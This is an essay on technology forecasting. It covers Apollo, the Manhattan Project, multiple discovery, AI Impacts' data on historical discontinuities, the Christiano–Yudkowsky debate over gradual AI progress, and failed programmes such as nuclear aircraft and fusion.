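Apollo cost about $25.8 billion, or roughly $260 billion in today's dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. NASA's budget peaked at about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, and more than half of that budget went to Apollo. Around 400,000 people worked for NASA and its contractors at the peak. In its best-funded year, Apollo cost a little under 0.4% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak. But Apollo's spending lasted much longer, and its total cost was about 3% of one year's GDP, compared with 0.75% for the Manhattan Project.

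### After the last Moon landing

Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has since. NASA decided in 1968, before the first landing, to stop making Saturn V rockets, and in 1970 it cancelled the last three planned missions. In April 2026 its Artemis II mission took four people around the Moon without landing, the first people to travel that far since 1972. As of October 2026, the American government aims to land people there in 2028, and China aims to do so by 2030.

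The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but no second country has landed a person on the Moon in the 57 years since the first landing. Difficulty explains only part of the difference. A bomb is useful to the second country that builds it, perhaps more so because a rival already has one. A Moon landing was mostly valuable for being first, and once the United States had won, neither side had much reason to keep paying. No customers would pay enough for trips to the Moon to cover the cost. Even the bomb programme shrank when its original purpose disappeared. Wellerstein notes that the American nuclear effort languished from the end of the war until the late 1940s.

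An estimate that Apollo brought Moon landings forward by more than half a century is probably too high, because winning the race also removed the main reason for anyone else to try. But Apollo does show that a state can reach a capability long before there is enough demand to sustain it. A forecaster who saw the landing in 1969 and expected regular flights to the Moon by 1980 would have been wrong, even though the technical problems had been solved.

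### One authority and a calculable target

In both programmes, one organisation could decide how the parts would fit together, which mattered because the parts were useless separately. Too heavy a lander would have needed a bigger rocket than the Saturn V, and a plutonium factory was useless without a bomb design that could use plutonium. Separate firms would each have had to invest without knowing whether the others would succeed. Groves could move money between uranium and plutonium, and Oppenheimer could reassign most of a laboratory in two weeks. The American uranium committee had access to much of the same science before 1942, but lacked the money and leadership to use it.

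This kind of authority is different from having a detailed plan. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper co-written by Lenfle on how the atomic bomb and first ballistic missile projects combined parallel trials with trial and error. Experienced project managers reacted with distaste when the researchers told them how the Manhattan Project had worked. They had learned to finish each phase and review it before paying for the next. That saves money when the steps are familiar, but Groves would have lost months at every stage if he had worked that way.

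The leaders could reasonably spend money before the technology was proven because physics limited how wrong they could be. Groves did not know whether a bomb needed ten pounds of plutonium or a thousand, but he had good reason to think that some amount in that range would explode. NASA could calculate what a Moon landing required, as earlier engineers had for satellites.

### How much of the science was already done

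People who favour open exploration can accept nearly all of this. Hahn was studying what happens to uranium when neutrons hit it, and had no weapon in mind. A university team in California discovered plutonium in early 1941, before the large programme began, and Apollo's engines grew out of missile research. On this view, the two programmes achieved results that other people's work had already made possible.

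That is largely true of Apollo, which needed no new physics, but only partly true of the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the government's official account of the project in 1945, said that many topics on the plutonium research list for 1943 were whole fields that scientists could have studied for years. Plutonium takes six solid forms between room temperature and its melting point, and metallurgists had to discover that adding gallium would keep it in a usable one. Nobody had studied how a metal ball behaves when explosives crush it evenly from all sides. The project's scientists found these things out on a schedule because they knew which questions they had to answer, so a programme can sometimes produce missing knowledge itself instead of waiting for open exploration.

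Discovering the basic effect is a different problem from developing a technology that uses it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and realised that it could have military uses. In 1934 Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it, but believed they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Physicists took four more years to discover that Fermi's team had split uranium.

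If a government had believed Szilard and started a Manhattan Project in 1934, it could have paid a hundred laboratories to repeat Fermi's experiment, and one of them might have looked into Noddack's suggestion. But almost nobody thought the suggestion was worth looking into, even though doing so was inexpensive, and a general with $2 billion would have had no better reason than anyone else to order it.

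## The case that inventions arrive when they are due, whoever makes them

When Hahn discovered fission in 1938, several other groups were close to it. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić in Paris were puzzling over the same kind of experiment, and so was Philip Abelson in California. Without Hahn, somebody else would probably have found fission within a year or two.

Supporters of the third view think this is the normal case. Once the stepping stones exist and people want the result, several of them look for it and one succeeds. It matters little whether the winner works for an army, a company or nobody. On this view, a forecaster should count how many results are still missing and pay much less attention to who is trying.

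### Inventions that people made more than once

The best-known evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) reports that they looked for every example between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

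Some cases fit this pattern very well. Four people discovered sunspots in 1611, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on Kelly's website. The telescope was then about three years old, so the discovery came almost as soon as people had the instrument.

Other cases fit the pattern less well. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, but Jouffroy's boat ran in France in 1783, 24 years before Fulton began commercial service in New York in 1807, and Fulton knew about earlier attempts. Railways and motors were enough for Robert Davidson to run a battery locomotive in Scotland in 1842, but it was impractical because zinc for the batteries cost far more than coal. Useful electric trains came about forty years later, when generators supplied cheap current.

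In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases. He thought many inventions that seem to have one inventor would have had several, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually drop the work and leave no record of it.

The difficulty is that a list of multiples leaves out everything that only one person invented, so it cannot show how common multiples are. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that inventors find each possible discovery independently and at random, with the same average number of finders for each. The number of finders then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared Merton's counts with this pattern in the 1960s. Merton had 179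 discoveries with two finders and 51 with three, which implies an average of 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85 finders per discovery. The model then fills in the missing rows:

| Independent finders | Merton's list | Model |
|---|---|---|
| None in the period | Not listed | about 490 |
| One | Not listed | about 420 |
| Two | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 |
| Four | 17 | 11 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 |

If the model is right, about 63% of the discoveries made had a single finder, and many others within reach had none. The bottom rows fit badly, probably because some discoveries attract far more people than others. That would raise the share with a single finder, but historians also forget second inventors, as Merton said, which would lower it.

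Newer evidence also depends on which inventions are counted. In a 2012 article called "The Myth of the Sole Inventor", the legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed famous inventions and found that nearly all had several independent or near-independent inventors. Duplication appears much rarer among ordinary patents. Until 2013 the American Patent Office had a procedure for deciding between applicants who claimed the same invention, and well under 1% of applications went through it. Patent claims are narrow, so this figure leaves out people who solved the same problem in different ways. Even so, the contrast makes sense, because more people work on valuable inventions than on minor improvements.

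### How long the next inventor would take

The time between the first and second independent inventions shows how much the first inventor mattered. If two people succeed independently a year apart, the invention would have come a year later without the first.

Suppose that k people are looking for an invention independently, and that each would take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The first success then takes 20/k years on average, and the second takes another 20/(k − 1) years.

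| People looking | Average wait for the first success | Average further wait for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | No second inventor |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 1 year | about 1 year |
| 100 | about 10 weeks | about 10 weeks |

A single person may bring an invention forward by decades if nobody else is working on it, but hardly changes the date if many others are. The difference depends heavily on how independently those others think, because a hundred people who share the same mistaken belief may do no better than one.

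Multiples are also better evidence that one inventor could have replaced another than that a company or hobbyist could have replaced a state. Most of the people on these lists were scientists and engineers with fairly similar means, working on things that one person could try. In orbital rocketry, only another state could have replaced the Soviet Union, since companies took decades to follow. When a trial costs tens of millions of dollars, the claim that someone will soon make an invention can only apply to people or organizations with that much money to spend.

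### Inventions that came late

If inventions arrive when they are due, few should arrive long after they became possible. The flying shuttle is a difficult case for this view. A weaver used to pass the shuttle, which carries the thread, from one hand to the other, so wide cloth needed two weavers. In 1733 the Englishman John Kay patented a shuttle that ran along a track between two boxes, with a cord to jerk it across. The historian Anton Howes often uses this example because the device needed little more than wood and string, and people had been weaving for thousands of years. Weavers who feared for their jobs opposed Kay, and manufacturers avoided paying him, which helps explain why the shuttle spread slowly but not why nobody had made one before.

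The bicycle is a less clear case. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with their feet. Pedals became common in the 1860s, the chain-driven "safety" bicycle appeared in 1885, and air-filled tyres followed in 1888. A good bicycle needs decent roads, as well as light wheels, a strong chain and smooth bearings, which workshops couldn't make cheaply much earlier. The modern bicycle may therefore have arrived more or less on time, but a wheelwright could have built Drais's machine centuries earlier.

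The delay for penicillin was shorter, and people knew what they were neglecting. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes a ten-year delay in developing the drug largely to scepticism and misunderstanding about its chemistry and medical value. Fleming insisted that penicillin was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain tried injecting it. Demand was enormous throughout, since doctors had few ways to treat bacterial infections.

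A rule that inventions arrive within ten years of becoming possible would be very useful to a forecaster, but one that allows a few thousand years is not. Defenders of the theory can always explain a long delay by suggesting that something else was missing, such as high enough wages or a culture that admired inventors, and they may be right. But if they add these conditions only after they know when the invention arrived, the theory becomes as hard to test as the claim that every successful programme was one stepping stone from its goal.

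Some discoveries seem to have come early. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, 34 years before three botanists reported similar results and drew attention to his paper. It had little influence in the meantime. During those years biologists learned a great deal about chromosomes and cell division, which put them in a much better position to see why his results mattered. Mendel's example is evidence that discoveries can come early, but it also suggests that a discovery can be too early to change much.

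General relativity may be a stronger example. Albert Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and many physicists think it could have taken decades longer without him. David Hilbert reached similar equations that same month, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer. This apparent multiple discovery therefore doesn't show how soon anyone would have found the theory without Einstein.

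### Whether technology is inevitable

The boldest recent version of the argument is "The future of AI is already written", a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They wrote that technologies emerge spontaneously once the necessary conditions exist, and compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They thought people could delay a technology but not prevent it. They therefore rejected the idea that society can choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that only assists them.

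Their conclusion suits their business, though that doesn't make it wrong. The comparison also allows for delay, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants dates. A capability that is certain to arrive could still come in 2030 or 2090, depending on what people do. Multiple discovery supports the claim that many inventions would have happened anyway, but it is little evidence that nobody could have held them back by trying.

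Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, gathered examples of such restraint in a late 2022 essay. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about half a million people a year. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them. Grace also listed nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Her most interesting example is the cloning and genetic modification of humans, which countries have barely pursued even without a treaty. A Chinese scientist went to prison after editing the genes of embryos that became babies.

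These examples show that a technology can stay out of use for decades even when people have the means and a reason to develop it, but not that it will stay out of use forever. Some of the technologies may also offer less than they seem to, as Grace acknowledged about certain weapons. Mechanize's founders could reply that AI promises larger and quicker gains than cloning does, so a country that held back would lose more. That is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on rewards and rivalry, which policy can change, so this is a weaker claim than inevitability.

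Other critics accept some of the argument. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and thinks it is possible to speed up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technology development. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees that technology largely shapes society but finds this alarming. It argues that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens will have to rely on the kindness of their rulers. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what limits human agency. Someone can therefore believe that AI will arrive whatever anyone does and still reject Mechanize's reasons for hurrying.

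The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun, any early change would lead somewhere radically different. Kelly applied the same thought experiment to technology and concluded that the same inventions would appear in a very similar order. *Are technologies inevitable* takes a position between them. The number of possible technologies is probably vast, people explore them haphazardly, and those that get an early lead tend to keep it. But the useful part may be small, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. The essay concludes that people can probably have a big influence on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds tend to appear eventually.

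This reading of the evidence is sensible, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's problem, because people can change when inventions arrive. The history of the Americas suggests how much the timing can vary. People there developed farming and cities without contact with Eurasia, but at different dates. People in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures but apparently no carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

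Evidence alone may not settle the argument. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. Some parts of the argument can still be tested, especially the claim that competition makes progress gradual.

### Why a weak version usually comes first

Gradualists argue that each level of a capability arrives when it is due. Suppose a machine worth a billion dollars is within reach of a large company. A worse machine worth ten million was probably within reach earlier, and somebody will have built it if enough people were looking. Customers then pay for improvements, rivals copy the design, and the competing builders use up the easy gains. By the time the billion-dollar machine arrives, several groups have machines nearly as good. On this view, sudden leaps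 happen mainly where few people were working on the technology.

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, likewise found that the first versions of major inventions were nearly always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. The first aeroplane to fly across the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough penicillin to save its first patient.

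Korzekwa also found that improvement often sped up once a new method existed:

| What people measured | Before the new method | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Doubled in about 300 years under sail | Doubled in about 50 years with steam, then twice in under 40 years with aircraft |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth × distance) | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years with optical fibre |
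| Brightest artificial light | Doubled every 10 years or so, 1800–1945 | Doubled every 6 months for over 15 years after the laser |

The brightest light became about a billion times brighter in 15 years, whereas at the old rate it would have become about three times brighter. A good version can therefore come soon after a poor first one. Computer chips are an exception, as Korzekwa points out, because they improved at a remarkably steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

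He also noticed that lesser-known advances usually came shortly before a famous one, as bright electrical lamps and explosive flashes did before the laser. Experts tended to disagree about which methods would work until somebody succeeded, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. If this pattern is general, disagreement among experts is weak evidence that an invention is far away.

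The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. It suggests that a well-funded programme with an urgent goal may skip the weak version that gradualists expect. In his outline of how AI might develop, Korzekwa makes the same exception for a state spending billions of dollars.

Korzekwa says his essay presents claims more than it justifies them, and he puts the chance that at least one of its patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. Many of his cases came from a search for sudden jumps in progress, in which the public suggested candidates and AI Impacts favoured those with clear measurements. Technologies without a clear first version, such as guns or mobile phones, were less likely to be included. At least one of his dates also looks wrong. He puts the Haber process for making fertiliser in 1920, after two rival processes, but a German factory was already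 using it in 1913. The pattern that first versions are poor has the best support of the four, partly because practical demands make a first version harder to build.

### What the Wright brothers knew

In September 2021 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about whether advanced AI would arrive gradually. Christiano expected AI to resemble most other technologies, like aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and computer chips. He thought Yudkowsky expected something like the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky answered that one could just as easily point to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane flew in December 1903 when earlier machines had not.

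Christiano replied that the Wrights' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, which was closely connected to why so few people were working on it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, framed the disagreement as whether the brothers had a secret, meaning important knowledge that others lacked, or whether plenty of people could see roughly where the invention lay but didn't think it would make them rich. Christiano granted that they "knew a bit of stuff" but thought that valuable technologies generally take far more work than one small group can do. Yudkowsky thought there could well be a secret, and that Christiano could accept one only because the industry was tiny and the first aeroplane nearly worthless.

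The history partly supports each side. The Wrights did know things that their rivals did not. They tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, found errors in the figures that others relied on, and worked out how to control an aircraft in all three directions. More money didn't make up for lacking this knowledge. The brothers spent about $1,000 of their own. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' flew.

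But the secret kept the Wrights ahead for only a few years. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, three years after they did. The Wrights flew a full circle in September 1904, and Henri Farman did so in France in January 1908. Without the brothers, the delay might have been longer than these gaps suggest, because French builders had heard about their gliders. The rewards were also small at first. The best flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and the US Army didn't buy an aeroplane until 1909. Few people in 1900 had a commercial reason to put serious money into the problem, so both explanations are probably true.

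They lead to different predictions for a field with large rewards. If the Wrights succeeded because the prize was small, a large prize will draw many well-funded rivals. They will find most of the secrets early, any leader will be only slightly ahead, and weaker versions of a capability will be on sale before the strong one appears. In the table of waiting times, the field moves from the top rows to the bottom ones. Christiano added that the largest gains from single ideas should shrink as a field grows. When the transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, it matched earlier translation systems with roughly 10 to 100 times less computing power. He did not expect another gain that large, and said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing power.

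If the secret explains their success, large rewards offer less protection. Investors mostly fund approaches they already believe in, so a hundred rivals may overlook the same idea for the same reason. Yudkowsky also thought groups of core researchers often work poorly beyond about fifty people, which would limit how much money could help. He expected more gains as large as the transformer's. A small group could then move well ahead of a crowded field, as Florey and Chain did by injecting a drug that others had dismissed.

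Bensinger had a more basic objection to using history. He argued that the power of a technology's first version depends on the physics of that technology, so the disappointing performance of the first steamships tells us little about other inventions. Someone in 1800 who heard that a new kind of physics would produce bombs able to destroy a city would have learned very little from the history of gunpowder. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the discussion, answered that history still provides a starting estimate. If one technology in twenty made a sudden leap, he would start with a 5% chance for the next and raise it on learning something specific, such as that the technology used entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI, which looked to him like a continuation of existing methods.

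Shah's approach is reasonable, but it needs a fair way to decide which fields were crowded. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and attributed this to how little anyone had spent on Go before. That may be correct, but people can describe almost any surprise as an uncrowded corner of a larger field once they know where it happened. For example, heavier-than-air flight had few serious builders in 1903, while balloons and airships had many. To test the gradualist claim fairly, researchers would have to define a field and record the spending in it before the next leap.

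## How large a gap a programme can cross

If a government spends heavily on a distant goal, Stanley and Lehman would expect it to fail unless the goal is one stepping stone away. Supporters of concentrated programmes think the government can produce several missing results itself. People who think inventions arrive when they are due expect it to finish only slightly ahead of somebody else.

Evidence on how large a gap a programme can cross comes from the history of programmes that missed their targets and from a search for sudden progress that AI Impacts ran between 2015 and 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the search's results for 37 trends, including the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing.

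### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in a trend a discontinuity, and measures it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it skips. In its example, a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and somebody now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a trend has grown by a steady percentage, the methodology uses that percentage instead of a fixed yearly amount. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be surprising.

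Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 | Egyptian state |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Company |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | Company, with government help |
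| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 | Company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | German state |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Company, competing for a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | Public authority |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 6,800 | American state |
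| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Soviet state |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Universities, largely with public grants |

Public bodies paid for five of the ten, companies for four and universities for one. No individual paid for any of them alone, though the American businessman Cyrus Field put a lot of his own money into the transatlantic telegraph and led all five attempts to lay a cable. The eight-year gap between the two working cables was mostly due to a lack of support, and Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

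The V-2's 1942 flight was 120 years ahead of the earlier trend in altitude. It is missing from the table because the Paris Gun had already broken that trend in 1918, which made it hard to say with confidence what should have come next.

Several of these projects were ahead of their time mainly because nobody else wanted to pay for them. After Egypt finished its tallest pyramid, nearly 4,000 years passed before anyone built something higher. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and the company that owned it never filled its holds. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time but wasn't worth building, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In these cases a rich sponsor made up for a lack of demand, and the technical gap may have been quite small.

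### What the size depends on

The largest figures depend heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. AI Impacts drew a straight line for the V-2, the transatlantic flight and the R-7, but assumed steady percentage growth for the bomb. Applying both methods to the same records gives very different answers:

| | If the record had risen by the same amount each year | If it had risen by the same percentage each year |
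|---|---|---|
| V-2, 1942 | 120 years | about 10 years |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years | about 100 years |
| R-7, 1957 | about 500 years | about 30 years |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | about 3.8 million years | about 6,800 years |

The record speed for an Atlantic crossing by air roughly doubled between 1937 and 1945, from about 138 knots to 288. If aircraft had kept improving at the same percentage rate, they would have matched the R-7 about 30 years after it flew. The straight-line extrapolation puts that date in the 25th century, which is implausible for a technology improving so quickly. The 500-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the Soviet Union was.

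The *Great Eastern* has the same problem. Grace points out that growth in the size of warships had been accelerating, and that the jump shrinks from about 400 years to between 11 and 13 years if we assume the acceleration continued.

Only the atomic bomb remains an enormous jump by either method. Grace lists several possible reasons, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge increase in spending, and the critical mass below which a chain reaction does not work at all. But her team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The Manhattan Project bought performance at almost any price, so poorer countries still had a large gap to cross after it succeeded.

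### Jumps that need no leap

The transatlantic flight shows how a record can jump without anyone skipping a step. The fastest liners crossed at 11 knots in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at 106 knots in a converted bomber. At the old rate, liners would have needed 361 years from 1909 to gain those 80 knots, so the flight came 351 years ahead of that trend.

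But aircraft did not suddenly become that much faster in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could already fly at about 26 knots in 1903, as fast as the record liner of 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross an ocean. Suppose that aircraft then became about 9% faster each year until they reached 106 knots. The size of the jump would depend on when they gained the range to cross:

| Year in which aircraft could first cross | Their speed | Jump in the record |
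|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 knots | about 6 years |
| 1910 | 45 knots | about 85 years |
| 1914 | 65 knots | about 170 years |
| 1919 | 106 knots | 351 years |

The aircraft improve at the same steady rate in every row. Their speed didn't count towards the record until their range passed about 1,600 miles, and by then they were already much faster than ships. This is a threshold effect, in which steady progress on one measure stays hidden until another reaches a fixed level.

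The R-7 crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is v²/g for launch speed v and gravitational acceleration g. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a missile with a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots would have avoided a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. At that speed, it would have fallen into the sea after less than 300 kilometres. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to break the speed record by a very large margin.

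Soviet engineers reached that range in stages. Between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s they flew missiles with ranges of about 270, 600 and 1,200 kilometres. None of these could cross an ocean, and none appears in the trend. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. The United States flew its Atlas missile over its full range in November 1958, 15 months after the R-7.

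The discoverers of the YBCO superconductor had an even shorter lead. Teams at the universities of Houston and Alabama announced it early in 1987, and a group in Beijing reported a similar result within weeks. A jump of more than a century can therefore fit the third view, because the size of a jump measures how far a record moved, not how long the next inventor would have taken.

Supplying a difficult missing result does not always cause a jump. Grace's team found no jump larger than ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths after penicillin arrived. An earlier drug was much more unpleasant but already worked about as well for patients who managed to take it.

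Competition may make jumps smaller. Between 1841 and 1909, when shipping lines competed for an unofficial title for the fastest liner, the only jump of ten years or more came from the steamship *Oregon* in 1884. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that jumps happen where people pay less attention, which Christiano would also expect. But the threshold effect complicates the comparison, because liners never had to improve in secret before they could compete.

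### Programmes that missed

A study of broken records leaves out programmes that never broke one. Five well-known examples aimed at goals that their supporters thought were within reach:

| Programme | Dates and money | Aim | Result | Main missing stepping stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961, about $1 billion | A bomber that could stay in the air for days | No aircraft flew on nuclear power | A light reactor and shield |
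| Controlled fusion, in many countries | Since about 1951; one project, ITER, will cost over €20 billion | Electricity from the reaction that powers the Sun | No net electricity by October 2026 | Control of very hot plasma |
| American War on Cancer | From 1971, with $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Cures, which some campaigners wanted by 1976 | Large gains against a few cancers; overall death rate rose until 1991 | Knowledge of what makes cells cancerous |
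| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992, about $400 million | Computers that could reason and understand ordinary language | Fast logic machines that few people bought | A way for computers to learn |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993, about $1 billion | A driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle planner | Useful parts, but no reliable driverless vehicle | Machine vision and enough computing power |

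### The aircraft that was too heavy

Engineers understood reactors and jet engines well enough to make a nuclear aircraft look feasible. In 1956 they ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor on the ground in Idaho. A modified B-36 bomber made 47 flights in the 1950s, some with a small reactor running on board, but the reactor never powered its engines.

The shield was a much harder problem. About 1.2 centimetres of lead halves the intensity of typical gamma rays, so cutting them by a factor of a million takes 20 halvings, or 24 centimetres of lead. A shield of that thickness around a reactor one metre in radius would weigh about 43 tonnes, without any neutron shielding. Designers saved weight by putting part of the shielding around the crew instead, which exposed anyone working near the aircraft to dangerous radiation. Every extra tonne also required more power from the reactor.

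The same reactor physics worked in a submarine. The US Navy's *Nautilus* first went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, and at more than 3,000 tonnes it could easily carry a heavy shield. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing. By then long-range missiles could do most of the aircraft's job.

The work still produced something useful to others. In 1954 engineers at Oak Ridge ran a small reactor fuelled by molten salt, a design they chose for the aircraft because it could run very hot at low pressure. The laboratory built a larger one in the 1960s, and engineers in China and at several private companies are now developing reactors based on that work.

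### Fusion in 2026

Physicists understood fusion reactions by the 1930s, and the first hydrogen bomb test set them off on a large scale in 1952. A power station must control the reaction at roughly 100 to 150 million degrees Celsius. At those temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and early researchers found that it escaped from their magnetic fields far faster than they expected. In 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved controlled fusion, but they withdrew the claim within months.

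The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California crushes tiny fuel pellets with lasers, so it doesn't need to hold plasma for long. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes how, on 5 December 2022, NIF first got more fusion energy from a pellet than the lasers had delivered. The New Indian Express' *The race to unlock near-limitless fusion energy* gives NIF's highest yield as 8.6 megajoules, from about 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, in April 2025. NIF achieved ignition for the 11th time in June 2026.

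That is a gain of about four at the pellet, but the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. If a power station turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, 8.6 megajoules would yield 3.4, so the pellet would have to release almost 90 times as much energy to cover the electricity used. More efficient lasers would narrow the gap a lot, as NIF's date from the 1990s. NIF's main purpose is research for the American nuclear arsenal, and it wasn't designed as a power station.

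Machines that hold plasma with magnets have made progress on a different part of the problem, keeping the plasma confined for longer. According to The New Indian Express, China's EAST kept plasma well confined for 1,066 seconds in 2025, while France's WEST has sustained a plasma for 1,337 seconds. Neither experiment produced net energy. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for Commonwealth Fusion Systems' own website, Shankland (2026) expects the company's SPARC to be the second machine to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the fuel.

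SPARC depends on magnets made with superconductors from the same family as YBCO, which physicists outside the fusion programmes discovered in 1987 without a power station in mind. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's design has a field of about 12.2 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 for ITER, the international machine under construction in France. Each cubic metre could therefore produce (12.2/5.3)⁴, or about 28 times, as much power. This is strong evidence for open exploration, although manufacturers still needed decades to turn a brittle ceramic into usable tape.

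Private investors now think fusion is close enough to risk money on. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). In *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, Banks (2026) reported that about 70% of fusion firms expected private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The fusion firm Helion hopes to supply Microsoft by 2028.

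Public researchers are more cautious. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times report, says that no fusion experiment has yet made more electricity than it used. It quotes ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, as ruling out a fusion plant on the grid within five to ten years. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune* reports that the European Commission wants two new test facilities running in the early 2030s to reduce the risks of the first power stations. Fusion may yet succeed, but it has already taken about 75 years.

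### Cancer and thinking machines

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for a concentrated effort to cure cancer, of the kind that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, had told Congress that doctors could make great progress without first solving every problem in basic research. He had some reason to think so, because he and others had found drugs that put childhood leukaemia into remission even though they didn't know what caused the disease.

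This approach worked for a few cancers. Most children with leukaemia now survive, and the drug cisplatin made testicular cancer largely curable. But researchers in 1971 didn't know what made a normal cell cancerous, so they had no general way to choose a target. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the chicken's own cells. Researchers later found many such genes, in combinations that varied between tumours, so curing cancer turned out to involve many separate goals. The American cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, partly because fewer people smoked.

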